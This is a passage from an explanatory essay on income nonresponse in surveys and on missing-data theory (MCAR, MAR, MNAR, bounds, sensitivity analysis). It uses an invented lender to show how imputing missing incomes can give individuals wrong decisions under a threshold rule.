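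People in larger households, people with investments or other additional income, and the self-employed were more likely to answer "don't know", which fits the effort motive. They also refused more often, though household size and additional income affected refusals less. Low trust and a strong attachment to conformity and security were associated with refusals but not with "don't know" answers. This suggests that people refuse mainly because the question is sensitive and answer "don't know" mainly because it is difficult.

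The researchers had no tax records, so they estimated indirectly how refusals and "don't know" answers were each related to income. They built a separate statistical model for each type of response. The predictors included household size, source of income, trust, values, age, sex and education, and the models also allowed for differences between countries and between interviewers. The researchers then applied both models to the people who had stated their income and compared the predicted probabilities across the ten income brackets.

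The predicted chance of refusing to answer fell as income rose, with a clear drop between households below the median and those above it. The predicted chance of answering "don't know" rose slightly, and the two were equal in the top bracket. Jabkowski and Piekut conclude that poorer people find the question more sensitive, while for the richest its sensitivity and difficulty matter about equally.

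They also conclude that the missing incomes are not ignorable, but the study's design does not support that conclusion. Income was not a predictor in either model, so the predicted chance of refusing can differ between income brackets only because the people in them differ in trust, education, household size and the other predictors, all of which the survey records. The result is good evidence against MCAR but is compatible with MAR, because refusal could still be unrelated to income among people who are alike in those respects. The researchers also acknowledge that everyone in the comparison had answered the income question, which is a further limitation.

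### Why the studies disagree about who refuses

The 1982 study found that higher earners were less likely to answer, the 2019 study found more nonresponse among both the lowest and highest earners, and the European study suggests that the poor were less likely to answer. The findings differ partly because the studies sampled different people. When Bollinger and colleagues restricted their data to married white male citizens who lived with their wives, the linear trend reversed and higher earners were less likely to answer, as Greenlees and his co-authors had found among similar men in the 1970s. The restricted sample included few poorly paid workers because all the men had full-time, year-round jobs.

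Findings also depend on the shape of the relationship an analyst allows for between earnings and nonresponse. Greenlees, Reece and Zieschang looked for a general tendency and did not examine nonresponse at different points in the earnings distribution. In 2013, Kline and Santos returned to the 1973 survey and its matched tax data and found a U-shape among men, with more nonresponse at both ends of the distribution than in the middle. The same population can show both this U-shape and a weak overall decline in response as earnings rise, if nonresponse is slightly more common at the top than at the bottom.

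The European survey that Jabkowski and Piekut studied asked about household income from every source, whereas Bollinger and colleagues studied the earnings of individual workers. The European respondents included pensioners, who refused more often than average and whom a study of workers mostly leaves out. Counting refusals and "don't know" answers together, as the American count does, would also have weakened Jabkowski and Piekut's result, because the two change in opposite directions as income rises.

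Nationality alone does not seem to account for the difference. Jabkowski and Piekut cite research on a long-running German household survey that found missing incomes concentrated at both ends of the distribution, as in the United States, and a British study whose results changed from one round of interviews to the next. The best-supported finding, from matched records, is that very low and very high earners among American workers withhold their incomes more often than those in between. How sharply withholding rises at each end, and whether refusals alone follow the same pattern, depends on the respondents and the questions.

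### People who answer one year and not the next

The Current Population Survey returns to the same address a year later, so researchers can see whether the same people withhold their income each time. In the 2019 study, 72.8% of the people they could follow answered the earnings questions in both years and 7.9% in neither. The other 19.3% answered in only one year, 10.3% in the first and 9.0% in the second. So about seven in ten of those who left the questions blank at least once answered them in the other year.

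Whether people reported their earnings was related to how those earnings changed. Among people who answered only in the second year, recorded earnings rose by about 5.5% after inflation. Among those who answered only in the first, they fell by about 1.7%. Among those who answered in both years, they rose by about 1.1%. A constant preference for privacy would not by itself produce these differences. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that people may withhold their earnings when those earnings have recently become very low or very high.

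*The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, the 2025 paper that lists ignorance, stigma and threat, follows switchers through matched records from 1996 to 2019. By the end, well over 20% of the people it follows were switching. Because a switcher answers in one of the two years, the researchers could compare that answer with the official record. Switchers' answers contained more random error than those of people who answered both times, even after the researchers allowed for mistakes in the records. Depending on the year, only 9% to 15% of the people who answered both times gave a figure within about 1% of the record, compared with roughly 6.5% to 9% of switchers.

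Bollinger and colleagues infer that people who are reluctant to answer also tend to answer carelessly, and that the least accurate respondents have become less likely to answer over time. They doubt that pressing reluctant people for a figure is worthwhile, because those who give in may supply an inaccurate one.

### How much income is missing now

In the 1980s, between 12% and 15% of workers in the annual supplement left the earnings questions unanswered. By 2015, 25% did. Another group answered the basic monthly survey but refused the whole supplement, so the Census Bureau filled in all of their supplement answers. Counting both groups, the Bureau was imputing the earnings of 43% of workers in its main income survey. The problem is specific to money, since only 3% to 5% of people failed to say how many weeks or hours they worked over the two decades before the 2019 study.

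More households are also refusing to take part at all. The weighted response rate for the annual supplement fell from 69.0% of eligible households in 2019 to 62.0% in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2025). The Atlanta Fed's *More than Missing Data* (2026) reports that the monthly survey's response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, and that households became less willing to respond after the 2025 federal government shutdown.

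A falling response rate does not bias an average if the people who drop out resemble those who stay. Until 2019, the Bureau's usual weights were enough to correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents, but they have not been since the 2020 survey. The Bureau linked addresses to tax forms and found that responding households now earn more than the full sample. As a result, published income figures have been about 2% to 3% too high, and the official poverty rate has been 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points too low. The published median income for Hispanic households was 3.8% too high in 2025, although the error for this group in 2024 was not statistically significant.

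The Bureau's experimental well-being statistics, which combine survey answers with administrative records, show the same pattern. In the July 2025 release, the Census Bureau (2025) reported that nonresponse had grown more among low-income households than among high-income ones from 2019 on. In September 2026, Newsroom America published a notice of a new analysis by the Bureau's Adam Bee and Jonathan Rothbaum, who found that nonresponse was still biasing national estimates of income and poverty, as it had for six years.

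These last findings are about unit nonresponse, where the household gives no answers, so they cannot be combined with the U-shaped curve for skipped questions. But they show that the link between income and nonresponse can change quickly. An analyst who found the usual weights sufficient for the 2017 to 2019 surveys would have been wrong to assume the same for 2020.

### From surveys to applications

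All of these studies concern surveys, where answering takes time and may be embarrassing but has few other consequences for the respondent. An applicant's answer helps decide whether they get the money, so some motives for withholding income in a survey carry over to applications better than others.

Of the reasons people withhold income in surveys, not knowing the figure probably carries over best to loan applications. A person with irregular shifts or several small jobs has the same difficulty giving an annual figure to a lender as to an interviewer, and an applicant asked for household income has to know what other people earn. Effort carries over less well, because someone who wants a loan has a reason to do the sums. Embarrassment may be weaker when there is no interviewer, as on an online form. Jabkowski and Piekut suggest letting survey respondents enter their income themselves, largely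 for this reason. They also suggest reminding people that their answers are confidential, but a lender cannot offer equivalent reassurance, because it wants the figure in order to judge the applicant.

Of the reasons for withholding income, fear of consequences changes most. The invented lender approves incomes of $52,000 or more, so an applicant who earns $80,000 gains by reporting it, while one who reports $30,000 is turned down. If applicants expect the lender to fill blanks with something near the average, only low earners have a reason to leave the box empty. Withholding should then become less common at the high-income end of the U and more common at the low-income end. For a benefit that goes only to people below an income limit, the incentive is reversed, and people above the limit have a reason to withhold. Both predictions fail if applicants expect the organisation to reject incomplete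 forms or to check incomes elsewhere. Economists use models of disclosure to study what people do when they know that others will draw conclusions from their silence.

People who apply for a means-tested benefit also differ from survey respondents. They come mostly from the lower part of the income distribution, so few of them could be at the high-income end of the survey curve. People who dislike disclosing their income may never apply, and the organisation would then have no record of them.

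Making the income box compulsory would remove the blanks, but some of the incomes entered might be inaccurate. The evidence on switchers suggests that some reluctant people would enter an inaccurate figure. Applicants, unlike survey respondents, also have a motive to shade their income. M would then be 0 for everyone, and the lender would have no sign of which incomes to doubt.

In the MNAR version of the invented lender, 40% of low earners and 10% of high earners withhold their income, a much larger difference than any in the matched records. If the lender's low earners instead withheld at about the rate of American men in the bottom tenth, 27%, and its high earners at about the rate of those in the eighth tenth, 18%, there would be 225 blanks, 135 of them from low earners. Respondents would average about $56,500 and withholders $50,000, compared with $60,000 and $40,000 in the original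 MNAR version. The distortion is smaller, but three in five of the withholders still earn $30,000.

Applicants may not behave like survey respondents, and incentives could easily push the rates further apart than this. To measure the rates among its own applicants, the lender would have to find out the true incomes of the people who left the box empty, as the Census Bureau's researchers did.

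## Why the data cannot show which class applies

Researchers could test whether Americans' missing earnings were MAR because Social Security records supplied the figures people had withheld. The lender has only its own 1,000 application forms, which cannot show whether the blanks are MAR or MNAR.

To test MAR among younger applicants, the lender would have to compare the withholding rates of high and low earners. It knows that 180 younger applicants reported $80,000, but not how many of the 140 younger withholders earn that much, so it cannot calculate the rates. Li explains in *Little's Test of Missing Completely at Random* that, in general, a test of MAR needs information about the missing values, which the analyst lacks.

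### What Little's test can reject

MCAR is easier to test because it has consequences for the values people did report. If everyone is equally likely to leave income blank, then the people who did so should be about the same age, on average, as the people who answered. In 1988 the statistician Roderick Little turned this idea into a general test. The analyst groups together all the records that have the same pattern of blanks and calculates

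d² = Σ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)ᵀ Sⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ).

For each pattern j, nⱼ is the number of people, ȳⱼ contains their averages on the variables they answered, and μ̂ⱼ contains the estimated averages of those variables for everybody. Sⱼ contains the estimated variances and covariances, which put the differences between ȳⱼ and μ̂ⱼ on a common scale. A d² much larger than chance would produce is evidence against MCAR.

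Little designed the test for quantities, so with two age groups the lender would compare proportions instead. In the MNAR version, 56% of withholders are younger, compared with 48% of respondents. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so the lender can reject MCAR by the usual 5% standard. But a rule that depended only on age could produce the same gap, so the result does not help the lender choose between MAR and MNAR.

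Failing to reject MCAR is even less informative. Suppose 125 younger and 125 older applicants withheld their income, and all 250 earned $30,000. Withholders and respondents would have exactly the same mix of ages, so the lender would find no evidence against MCAR, even though only low earners had withheld.

Li's example could lead readers to conclude more than the test supports. It uses invented blood-test results for 371 people, of whom only 122 have all four measurements. Little's test rejects MCAR (p = 0.028). Li then applies an extended version, which allows blanks to depend on variables known for everyone. With weight, age and sex included, the p-value rises to 0.32, and Li concludes that it is reasonable to assume this kind of dependence, a special case of MAR. But the extended test still compares only values that are present, and Li acknowledges that adding variables can weaken it.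 The lender would also get a high p-value if only low earners withheld their incomes.

*A generalization of a U-statistics-based MCAR Test* (2025) mentions MAR+, a testable substitute for MAR that Potthoff and colleagues proposed in 2006. MAR+ is a different assumption from MAR, so even if the data pass its test, analysts must still judge whether withholding depends on income.

### A MAR model that fits equally well

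Comparing how well a MAR model and an MNAR model fit the same data cannot show which class applies. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

The proof splits the model into two factors:

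f(obs, mis, M) = f(obs, M) × f(mis | obs, M).

The first factor covers what the analyst can see, which is the reported values and the positions of the blanks. The second describes the missing values. Its probabilities sum to 1 over all the values that could be missing, so it drops out of the likelihood. The analyst can therefore keep the first factor of any MNAR model and replace the second with one that satisfies MAR, without changing the fit. When only one variable has blanks, as in the lender's case, the replacement gives nonrespondents the same distribution of incomes as respondents with the same recorded values. When blanks are scattered over several variables, finding the replacement takes more calculation, but one still exists.

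The table compares the true rule in the lender's MNAR version with its MAR counterpart. Each cell gives the figure for people who earn $30,000, then the figure for people who earn $80,000.

| | True MNAR rule | MAR counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants at each income | 300 and 200 | 250 and 250 |
| Their chance of withholding | 40% and 10% | 28% and 28% |
| Older applicants at each income | 200 and 300 | 154 and 346 |
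| Their chance of withholding | 40% and 10% | 22% and 22% |
| Younger applicants who answer | 180 and 180 | 180 and 180 |
| Older applicants who answer | 120 and 270 | 120 and 270 |
| Blanks (younger, then older) | 140 and 110 | 140 and 110 |
| Mean income of all 1,000 | $55,000 | $59,800 |

The lender can see only the three rows showing answers and blanks, and the two columns are identical in those rows. The MAR reading fits the records perfectly but overstates the mean income by $4,800. Data from a million applicants would not show which column is correct, because both predict the same proportions of answers and blanks.

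The 140 younger withholders could include anywhere from 0 to 140 high earners, and the 110 older withholders could include anywhere from 0 to 110. That gives 141 × 111 = 15,651 combinations, all equally consistent with the 750 answers.

Analysts sometimes publish tests of MAR against a particular MNAR model. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if that MNAR model is correct, and the observed data cannot confirm the part of the model that describes the missing values.

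### Bounds without assumptions

The lender can still work out the range all these readings cover. The 750 reported incomes total $45 million. The mean for the 1,000 applicants is $52,500 if all 250 withholders earn $30,000, and $65,000 if they all earn $80,000. If the reported incomes are accurate, the true mean lies between these two figures, whatever the missingness mechanism.

In general, let p be the proportion of people whose value is missing, ȳ the mean of the reported values, and L and U the lowest and highest values possible. Then

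(1 − p)ȳ + pL ≤ true mean ≤ (1 − p)ȳ + pU.

The width of the range is p(U − L), here 0.25 × $50,000 = $12,500. Real incomes have no fixed ceiling, so the mean may have no upper bound. Proportions such as a poverty rate are more suitable because they always lie between 0% and 100%.

The economist Charles Manski has promoted such bounds since the 1980s. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, applies them to the share of US families in poverty, using the income supplement to the Current Population Survey.

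| Year | Families interviewed | Families with missing income data | Poverty rate without assumptions | Poverty rate with hot-deck values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 89,063 | 43.6% | 11.0% to 31.5% | 14.6% |
| 2011 | 86,038 | 38.4% | 13.9% to 33.9% | 17.6% |

The ranges are about half as wide as one would expect from the proportion of families with missing data, presumably because many of those families reported enough income to put them above the poverty line. In both years the hot-deck figure falls in the lowest fifth of the range. It could be right, but Manski complains that the survey's documentation contains no evidence that the copied incomes resemble the missing ones. In a document about a separate housing survey, the Census Bureau admitted it did not know how close its imputed values were to the real ones.

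Manski extends the criticism to multiple imputation. Drawing several values instead of one does not help if the analyst draws them all from the wrong distribution. In the lender's MNAR version, multiple imputation under MAR would produce a 95% interval for the mean of roughly $58,000 to $62,000. The interval allows for chance but not for the possibility that MAR is false, and the true mean of $55,000 is well outside it.

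Manski (2014), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, accepts that the bounds are wide. If the calculation also covers households that refused the whole survey, the 2011 poverty rate could be anywhere from 12.8% to 39.0%. He reports that colleagues raise the usual objection, that such ranges are too wide to be useful, and answers that the width reflects how little the data establish. He argues that anyone who publishes a narrower figure should say which assumption narrowed it.

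Such an assumption can be much weaker than MAR. The lender might assume only that withholders earn no more, on average, than respondents of the same age. The range would then run from $52,500 to $59,800, with the MAR estimate as its upper limit. In *Credible Interval Estimates of the Size and Legal Composition*, Mira and Bollinger also consider ranges for citizenship, another sensitive question, which a growing share of people in a large US survey have left unanswered. Official figures assume that those people have the same legal status, on average, as the people who answered.

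### Finding some of the missing incomes

Information from outside the incomplete data can narrow the range further. Hokayem, Bollinger and Ziliak (2015), in *The Role of CPS Nonresponse in the Measurement of Poverty*, call the widest bounds extreme because researchers who can link a survey to earnings records know a lot about the people who did not answer. They used such records for 1997 to 2008 and estimated that the US poverty rate was about one percentage point higher than the official figure, or two to three million more people in poverty.

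Linking also requires assumptions, partly because the records omit some earnings. Hokayem and colleagues measured the resulting gap between survey answers and records among people who had both, then assumed the same gap among nonrespondents. For nonrespondents without a record, they also assumed that the difference in poverty between people with and without records was the same as among respondents. The result would be wrong if, for example, people with undeclared earnings were especially likely to refuse to answer the earnings question.

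A more direct approach is to follow up with the people who withheld their incomes. Suppose the lender picks 50 of its 250 withholders at random and asks them for payslips. Thirty comply, of whom 24 earn $30,000 and 6 earn $80,000. If the other 20 are all low earners, 88% of the sample earn $30,000, and if they are all high earners, 48% do. Applying these percentages to all 250 withholders gives an overall mean between $54,000 and $59,000, a range less than half as wide as before. Allowing for sampling error, with only 50 people sampled, would widen this range. These bounds require no assumption about the incomes of the 20 who still refuse, whereas treating them like the 30 who complied would mean assuming MAR again within the sample.

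### Modelling the missing incomes

Analysts who cannot obtain any of the missing incomes can model them. A selection model has one equation for income and another for whether people answer, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. A correlation of zero means the blanks are ignorable. To estimate the correlation, analysts usually assume that the unexplained parts follow a normal distribution, which is bell-shaped. If the reported incomes look lopsided, analysts attribute the missing part of the curve to the people who didn't answer.

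Rubin used an invented example to show how much an estimate depends on the assumed shape of the population. A survey approaches 1,000 people and 500 answer, and their answers look like the upper half of a bell curve. The data fit two explanations. If the 500 are a random half of the population, their average is a good estimate for everyone. If the population is bell-shaped, the other 500 are the missing lower half, and the population average is about equal to the lowest answer anyone gave.

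The same difficulty affected a selection model that Lillard, Smith and Welch built for American earnings. When they assumed a bell curve for earnings in dollars, the model predicted that nonrespondents earned less than similar respondents. When they assumed one for the logarithm of earnings, it predicted that nonrespondents earned more. An intermediate scale fitted the data better and gave average earnings of about $18,000, compared with $16,000 from the hot deck. Rubin objected that if real earnings are lopsided on that scale, the hot deck could be right and the correction wrong. A similar model by Greenlees, Reece and Zieschang predicted nonrespondents' incomes fairly well, but they could confirm this only by checking official records.

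A variable that affects whether people answer, but not what they earn, makes a selection model less dependent on the assumed shape. Suppose the lender gives half its applicants, chosen at random, a form that explains why it wants their income, and only 10% of them leave the box blank. The bounds for that half are $5,000 wide. Because the forms were assigned at random, the same bounds apply to all applicants, apart from sampling error. This works only if the explanation doesn't lead people to misstate their income.

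Without random assignment, the analyst has to argue that the variable is unrelated to income. Hokayem and colleagues used the number of months a household had been in the survey to model poverty among nonrespondents without records, and called the strong assumptions this required the most tenuous part of the approach. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used such variables to bound poverty rates in ten European countries, allowing for both missing incomes and errors in reported ones.

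A pattern-mixture model divides the problem differently:

selection model: f(income) × P(M | income)

pattern-mixture model: P(M) × f(income | M).

Both products describe the same joint distribution, but the second isolates the unobserved part, the distribution of income among people who withheld it. The analyst typically fills in the blanks under MAR and then shifts the filled-in values by a stated amount. In the lender's MNAR version, imputation under MAR gives the withholders an average income of about $59,200. Every $4,000 the lender subtracts from each withholder's filled-in income lowers the overall mean by $1,000. A shift of about $19,200 would produce the true mean of $55,000, but the lender cannot work out that amount from the 750 answers.

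Because the data cannot determine the shift, analysts run a sensitivity analysis, in which they try several plausible shifts and report how the conclusion changes. If the lender only wants to know whether mean income exceeds $57,000, the answer stays "yes" unless people who withhold their income earn at least $11,200 less than respondents of the same age. It is easier to debate whether a gap that large is realistic than to debate the correlation in a selection model.

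### An income survey in Florence

In *An Analysis of Nonignorable Nonresponse to Income in a Survey*, Giusti and Little (2011) carried out a sensitivity analysis on a labour survey of Florence, Italy. The city's interviewers questioned 3,209 people in four rounds from April 2002 to January 2003. Each person took part in only one or two rounds, so many monthly incomes were missing by design. Others were missing because 29% to 37% of the employed people interviewed in each round would not state their income.

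MAR was reasonable for the rounds in which the survey did not interview a person, because the survey's timetable had nothing to do with anyone's pay, but it was doubtful for refusals. Giusti and Little first filled in all the gaps under MAR, using age, education, type of job, income in other rounds and other variables to make 25 completed copies of the data. They then raised the imputed incomes for only the people who had refused.

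On a logarithmic scale, the increase was k times the residual standard deviation, which measures how far reported incomes typically lie from the model's predictions. The values of k were 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The increase applied to every refusal in one set of results and, in the other, only to people who had never stated an income, on the view that someone who answered in one round and refused in another could be treated as MAR.

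| Increase for refusers | Average annual earnings, every refusal raised | Average annual earnings, only people who never answered raised |
|---|---|---|
| None (MAR) | €15,532 | €15,532 |
| k = 0.8 | €16,762 | €16,381 |
| k = 1.2 | €17,837 | €16,921 |
| k = 1.6 | €18,772 | €17,591 |

The largest increase raised average earnings by about a fifth. Ignoring the blanks gave an average monthly income of €1,221 and imputing them under MAR gave €1,198, a much smaller difference.

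Giusti and Little then compared their estimates with the city's tax records, which implied average annual earnings of about €18,400. They judged three of the shifted estimates (€17,837, €18,772 and €17,591) consistent with this figure. That is generous, since by their own standard errors only €18,772 is within two standard errors of the tax figure. The MAR estimate is much further away than any of the three. But this doesn't prove that refusers earned more, because people who answered may have understated their pay, which would also make the survey average too low.

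The analysis also considered only upward shifts. If refusals cluster at both ends of the earnings distribution, as in the American records, errors at the two ends can cancel out in the average. Giusti and Little suggest that an analyst worried about this could widen the spread of the imputed incomes instead of raising them all.

### Whether to assume MAR anyway

Molenberghs and colleagues see their theorem as a reason to be careful with MNAR models, and they defend MAR as a sensible choice for the main analysis. Their evidence comes from a survey that asked 2,074 Slovenians, about a month before the vote on independence from Yugoslavia, whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Staying at home counted as a "no", so the researchers wanted to estimate the share of people who would both turn out and vote "yes".

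| Method | Estimated "yes" share |
|---|---|
| Using only people who answered every question | 92.8% |
| Bounds without assumptions | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Nine models, eight of them MNAR | 74.1% to 89.2% |
| MAR, using the two main questions | 89.2% |
| MAR, adding a related question about secession | 88.3% |
| Actual result | 88.5% |

The first estimate lies outside the bounds, so it is impossible for this sample. Some people who skipped one question had answered the other in a way that already made them a "no", and dropping them discarded that information. Incomplete data can therefore rule out some methods, even though they cannot separate MAR from MNAR. Four of the models fitted the data perfectly but implied very different things about the missing answers, and all four had the same MAR counterpart, at 89.2%. Both MAR estimates were within a percentage point of the actual result.

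This is a good result for MAR, but it could be known only after the vote. People also had four weeks to change their minds, so a survey estimate could match the outcome partly by luck. Many Slovenians who said "don't know" may have been undecided, whereas someone who withholds their income usually knows the figure.

A more general defence is to use variables related to income. The better they predict it, the less withholders can differ from similar respondents, and the less harm a false MAR assumption can do. The Florence method reflects this, because an income stated in another round makes the prediction more accurate and reduces the residual standard deviation, so the same k produces a smaller increase. MAR also has some support from a 1986 study by David and colleagues, cited by Giusti and Little, which matched the Current Population Survey to tax data and found no evidence against it.

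Bollinger and colleagues did find such evidence in a much larger match. Many nonrespondents had unusual earnings for people like them, and related variables fail to predict how a person's earnings differ from those of similar people. Adding more variables of the same kind may therefore improve the prediction for most people but do little for those most likely to withhold their income. A past income or a bank balance would help more, because it reflects what that person earns. The lender has only age, which predicts income poorly, so it has little basis for assuming MAR.

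## How a value can be right on average and wrong for the person

Suppose the lender's blanks are MAR, and it fills each one with the average income for the applicant's age group. The filled-in incomes of the 250 applicants who withheld theirs average $58,000, which matches their true average, but 100 of the 250 still get the wrong decision.

A decision is wrong here if it differs from the one the lender's own rule would give using the person's actual income. Whether the rule is sensible or fair is a separate question.

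### The argument

Three premises lead to the conclusion that imputation will produce some wrong decisions:

1. An imputed value depends only on what the lender observed, plus chance if the method uses random draws.
2. People who are alike in everything the lender observed can still have different incomes.
3. A threshold rule gives opposite decisions to people on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Two older applicants leave the income box empty. One earns $30,000 and the other $80,000, but their forms are identical, so the program fills in $60,000 for both and approves both. With their true incomes, the rule would approve only the second. Filling in $40,000 instead would wrongly decline the second applicant rather than wrongly approve the first. A random draw for each would be just as likely to get both decisions wrong as to get both right.

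The imputation model in this example has no flaw. Older applicants earn $60,000 on average, and so do older applicants who withhold their income. The error comes from treating the group's average as one person's income.

Of the three premises, only the second can fail in practice. The people in the New York survey who had worked zero months had no earnings, so for them the observed data settled the missing value. Even a very inaccurate imputation is harmless if everyone with the same observed values is on the same side of the cut-off. What matters is

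p = P(x ≥ t | obs, M = 1),

the share of withholders with given observed values whose income x reaches the cut-off t. If p is 0 or 1, the lender can get every decision right. Otherwise the best it can do is give all of them the decision that suits the majority, which is wrong for the minority, a share equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. For the older applicants p is 0.6, so the lender will be wrong about at least 40% of them on average. A cleverer method cannot lower that figure without more information about each person.

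MNAR adds another source of error. The lender has to estimate p from the people who answered. Under MAR, p is the same for the people who withheld their answers, but under MNAR it differs, so the lender may make the wrong decision for the majority as well.

### Wrong decisions among the 250

The table counts the decisions for the three versions of the lender's blanks. "Eligible" withholders are those who earn $80,000. A random draw picks one of the incomes reported by people in the same age group. The results for random draws are expected values, rounded to whole people.

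| Class | Method | Eligible | Approved | Eligible but refused | Ineligible but approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | Age-group means | 125 | 125 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| MAR | Age-group means | 140 | 200 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| MAR | Random draws | 140 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| MNAR | Age-group means | 50 | 250 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| MNAR | Random draws | 50 | 146 | 19 | 115 | 135 |

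MCAR is the most favourable class for statistics, but it doesn't protect these people from wrong decisions. The lender approves 125 withholders, which matches the number who are eligible, but 50 of those it approves are ineligible, and it refuses 50 who are eligible.

In the MAR version, the younger withholders' filled-in income of $50,000 is $2,000 below the cut-off, so the lender refuses all 50, including 20 who earn $80,000. It approves all 200 older withholders, including 80 who earn $30,000. If the lender instead fills in each income with a random draw from the person's age group, each younger withholder has a 40% chance of approval and each older one a 60% chance. The expected number of approvals is then 50 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.6 = 140, the correct total. But in either age group, a person's drawn and true incomes have a 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% chance of falling on opposite sides of the cut-off,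 so the expected number of wrong decisions among the 250 withholders is 120.

In the MNAR version, the respondents' averages in both age groups ($55,000 and about $64,600) exceed the cut-off, so the lender approves all 250 withholders, 200 of whom earn $30,000. If the lender had known the true mechanism, it would have estimated about $37,100 for younger withholders and $43,600 for older ones and declined all 250, which would have been wrong for 50 of them. Wrongly assuming MAR therefore raises wrong decisions from 50 to 200.

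That version exaggerates how strongly withholding depends on income. Withholding rates closer to those in the matched American records leave 225 incomes blank, and filling them with age-group means leads to 90 wrong decisions. A lender that knew the true mechanism would also make at least 90, so the false assumption does no extra harm here. This is partly luck, because the younger group's filled-in income is about $51,400. If the cut-off were $51,000, the lender would approve everyone in that group with a blank income and make 135 wrong decisions.

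### Deciding at the average income

Under MAR, age-group means give the correct average income and the wrong number of approvals, 200 instead of 140. Averaging people's incomes and then applying the rule is different from applying the rule to each person and then averaging the decisions:

decision at the average: approve if E(x | age) ≥ t

average of the decisions: P(x ≥ t | age).

When the group average replaces a missing value, the rule declines younger applicants, although it would approve 40% of them using their true values. It approves older applicants, although it would approve only 60% of them using their true values. The average gives the right decision for everyone in a group only when all their true values are on the same side of the cut-off.

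The total is wrong because the lender uses a threshold. Suppose the lender instead charged every applicant a fee of 1% of income. The 250 withholders should pay $145,000 altogether, and a fee based on their filled-in incomes would raise exactly that. Individuals would still pay the wrong amount (a younger low earner would pay $500 instead of $300), but the overcharges and undercharges would cancel out. With a threshold, the errors need not cancel out, because the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off an income falls, however large the gap.

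Nobody in the invented population earns between $30,000 and $80,000, so moving the cut-off within that range doesn't change the correct decisions. But the filled-in incomes lie in that range, so the decisions based on them depend on where the cut-off is.

| Cut-off | Withholders approved under MAR, using age-group means | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 250 | 110 |
| $52,000 | 200 | 100 |
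| $65,000 | 0 | 140 |

At $65,000 the lender refuses all 250 withholders because their averages are too low, although more than half of them earn $80,000.

### Why the better statistical method is worse for individuals

Statisticians usually prefer random draws to averages, and they have good reasons. In a simulation, van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, deleted half the values of a variable and compared two ways of replacing them: the best prediction, and the best prediction plus random noise. In one test the chance of deletion depended on a predictor that was always observed (MAR), and the predictors explained only about a fifth of the variation in the incomplete variable. Both methods got the average right. The results differed in other respects:

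| | True data | Best prediction | Prediction plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Share above the top-tenth cut-off | 10.0% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Mean squared error of the filled-in values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The predictions bunch around the average, so few of them reach a high cut-off. If a scholarship went to everyone above that cut-off, 100 people in every 1,000 would qualify on their true values but only 39 on the completed records, so at least 61 would lose out. When the predictors explained about 80% of the variation, the share above the cut-off was 8.9%, much closer to the true 10%.

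Adding noise corrected the share but doubled the mean squared error. Let σ² be the variance of true values around the prediction, which is also the prediction's mean squared error. A random draw also has variance σ² around the prediction, independently of the true value, so the expected squared distance between the draw and the true value is σ² + σ² = 2σ². For the lender, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rises from about $24,500 with age-group means to about $34,600 with random draws.

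*Imputation is not prediction*, a section of van Buuren's textbook, warns against choosing a method by how closely it reproduces the missing values, because the closest method gives biased estimates and overconfident conclusions. That is sound advice for studying a population, but a lender deciding about one applicant has a different aim. Random noise in the filled-in value makes the lender's decision less likely to be correct. It also means that two people with identical forms, or one person who applies twice, can get opposite answers by chance. Hot decks have a similar effect, since the result depends on whose income the program happens to copy.

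Filling in averages can lead to more wrong decisions than filling in random draws. If a share p of a group is above the cut-off, giving everyone the majority's decision is wrong for the smaller of p and 1 − p, while random draws are wrong for 2p(1 − p), which is never smaller. But an average can fall on the minority's side of the cut-off. With the cut-off at $65,000, age-group means lead to 140 wrong decisions under MAR, while draws still lead to 120. Draws also do better in the MNAR version, with 135 wrong decisions against 200, because they happen to lead to refusals for some of the low earners who are approved when averages are used.

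Tests of accuracy and tests of statistical quality can therefore rank the same methods differently. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted answers from opinion surveys and had language models fill them in. They compared 84 ways of setting up one model, ranking each by how often it recovered the deleted answer and by how well the completed data reproduced a known statistical relationship. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32 at most, and near zero or negative when the deletions were MNAR. The rankings did agree for a smaller model, but a lender still cannot assume that a method with a good record in surveys will be accurate about its applicants.

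The choice of method can also decide individual cases. If the lender switched from age-group means to random draws under MAR, it would reverse about 100 of its 250 decisions, although a statistician could defend either method. The choice can also affect people who answered every question, if an organisation trains a model on the completed records. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) studied models that predict people's incomes. For each imputation method, they compared models that performed about equally well and measured the share of people who could receive conflicting predictions. That share ranged from 14% to 24% across methods. They had designed some of the methods to raise or lower it, so the range shows what a developer could achieve deliberately, and ordinary methods may differ less.

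### Which groups get the wrong decisions

An imputation method can be equally accurate for withholders in every group and still do more harm to some groups than others. The share of a group that gets a wrong decision is

share who withhold × share of withholders decided wrongly.

In the missing-at-random (MAR) version, filling in the age-group mean leads to the wrong decision for 40% of applicants who withhold their income, in both age groups. But 40% of older applicants withhold their income and only 10% of younger ones do, so these wrong decisions affect 16% of all older applicants and 4% of all younger ones.

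All 80 wrong decisions about older people are approvals, while all 20 about younger people are refusals, which means the lender refuses one in ten eligible younger applicants and no eligible older ones. With random draws, it refuses 6% of eligible younger applicants and 16% of eligible older ones. A lender that switched to random draws to get the total number of approvals right would move most of the wrongful refusals from younger applicants to older ones.

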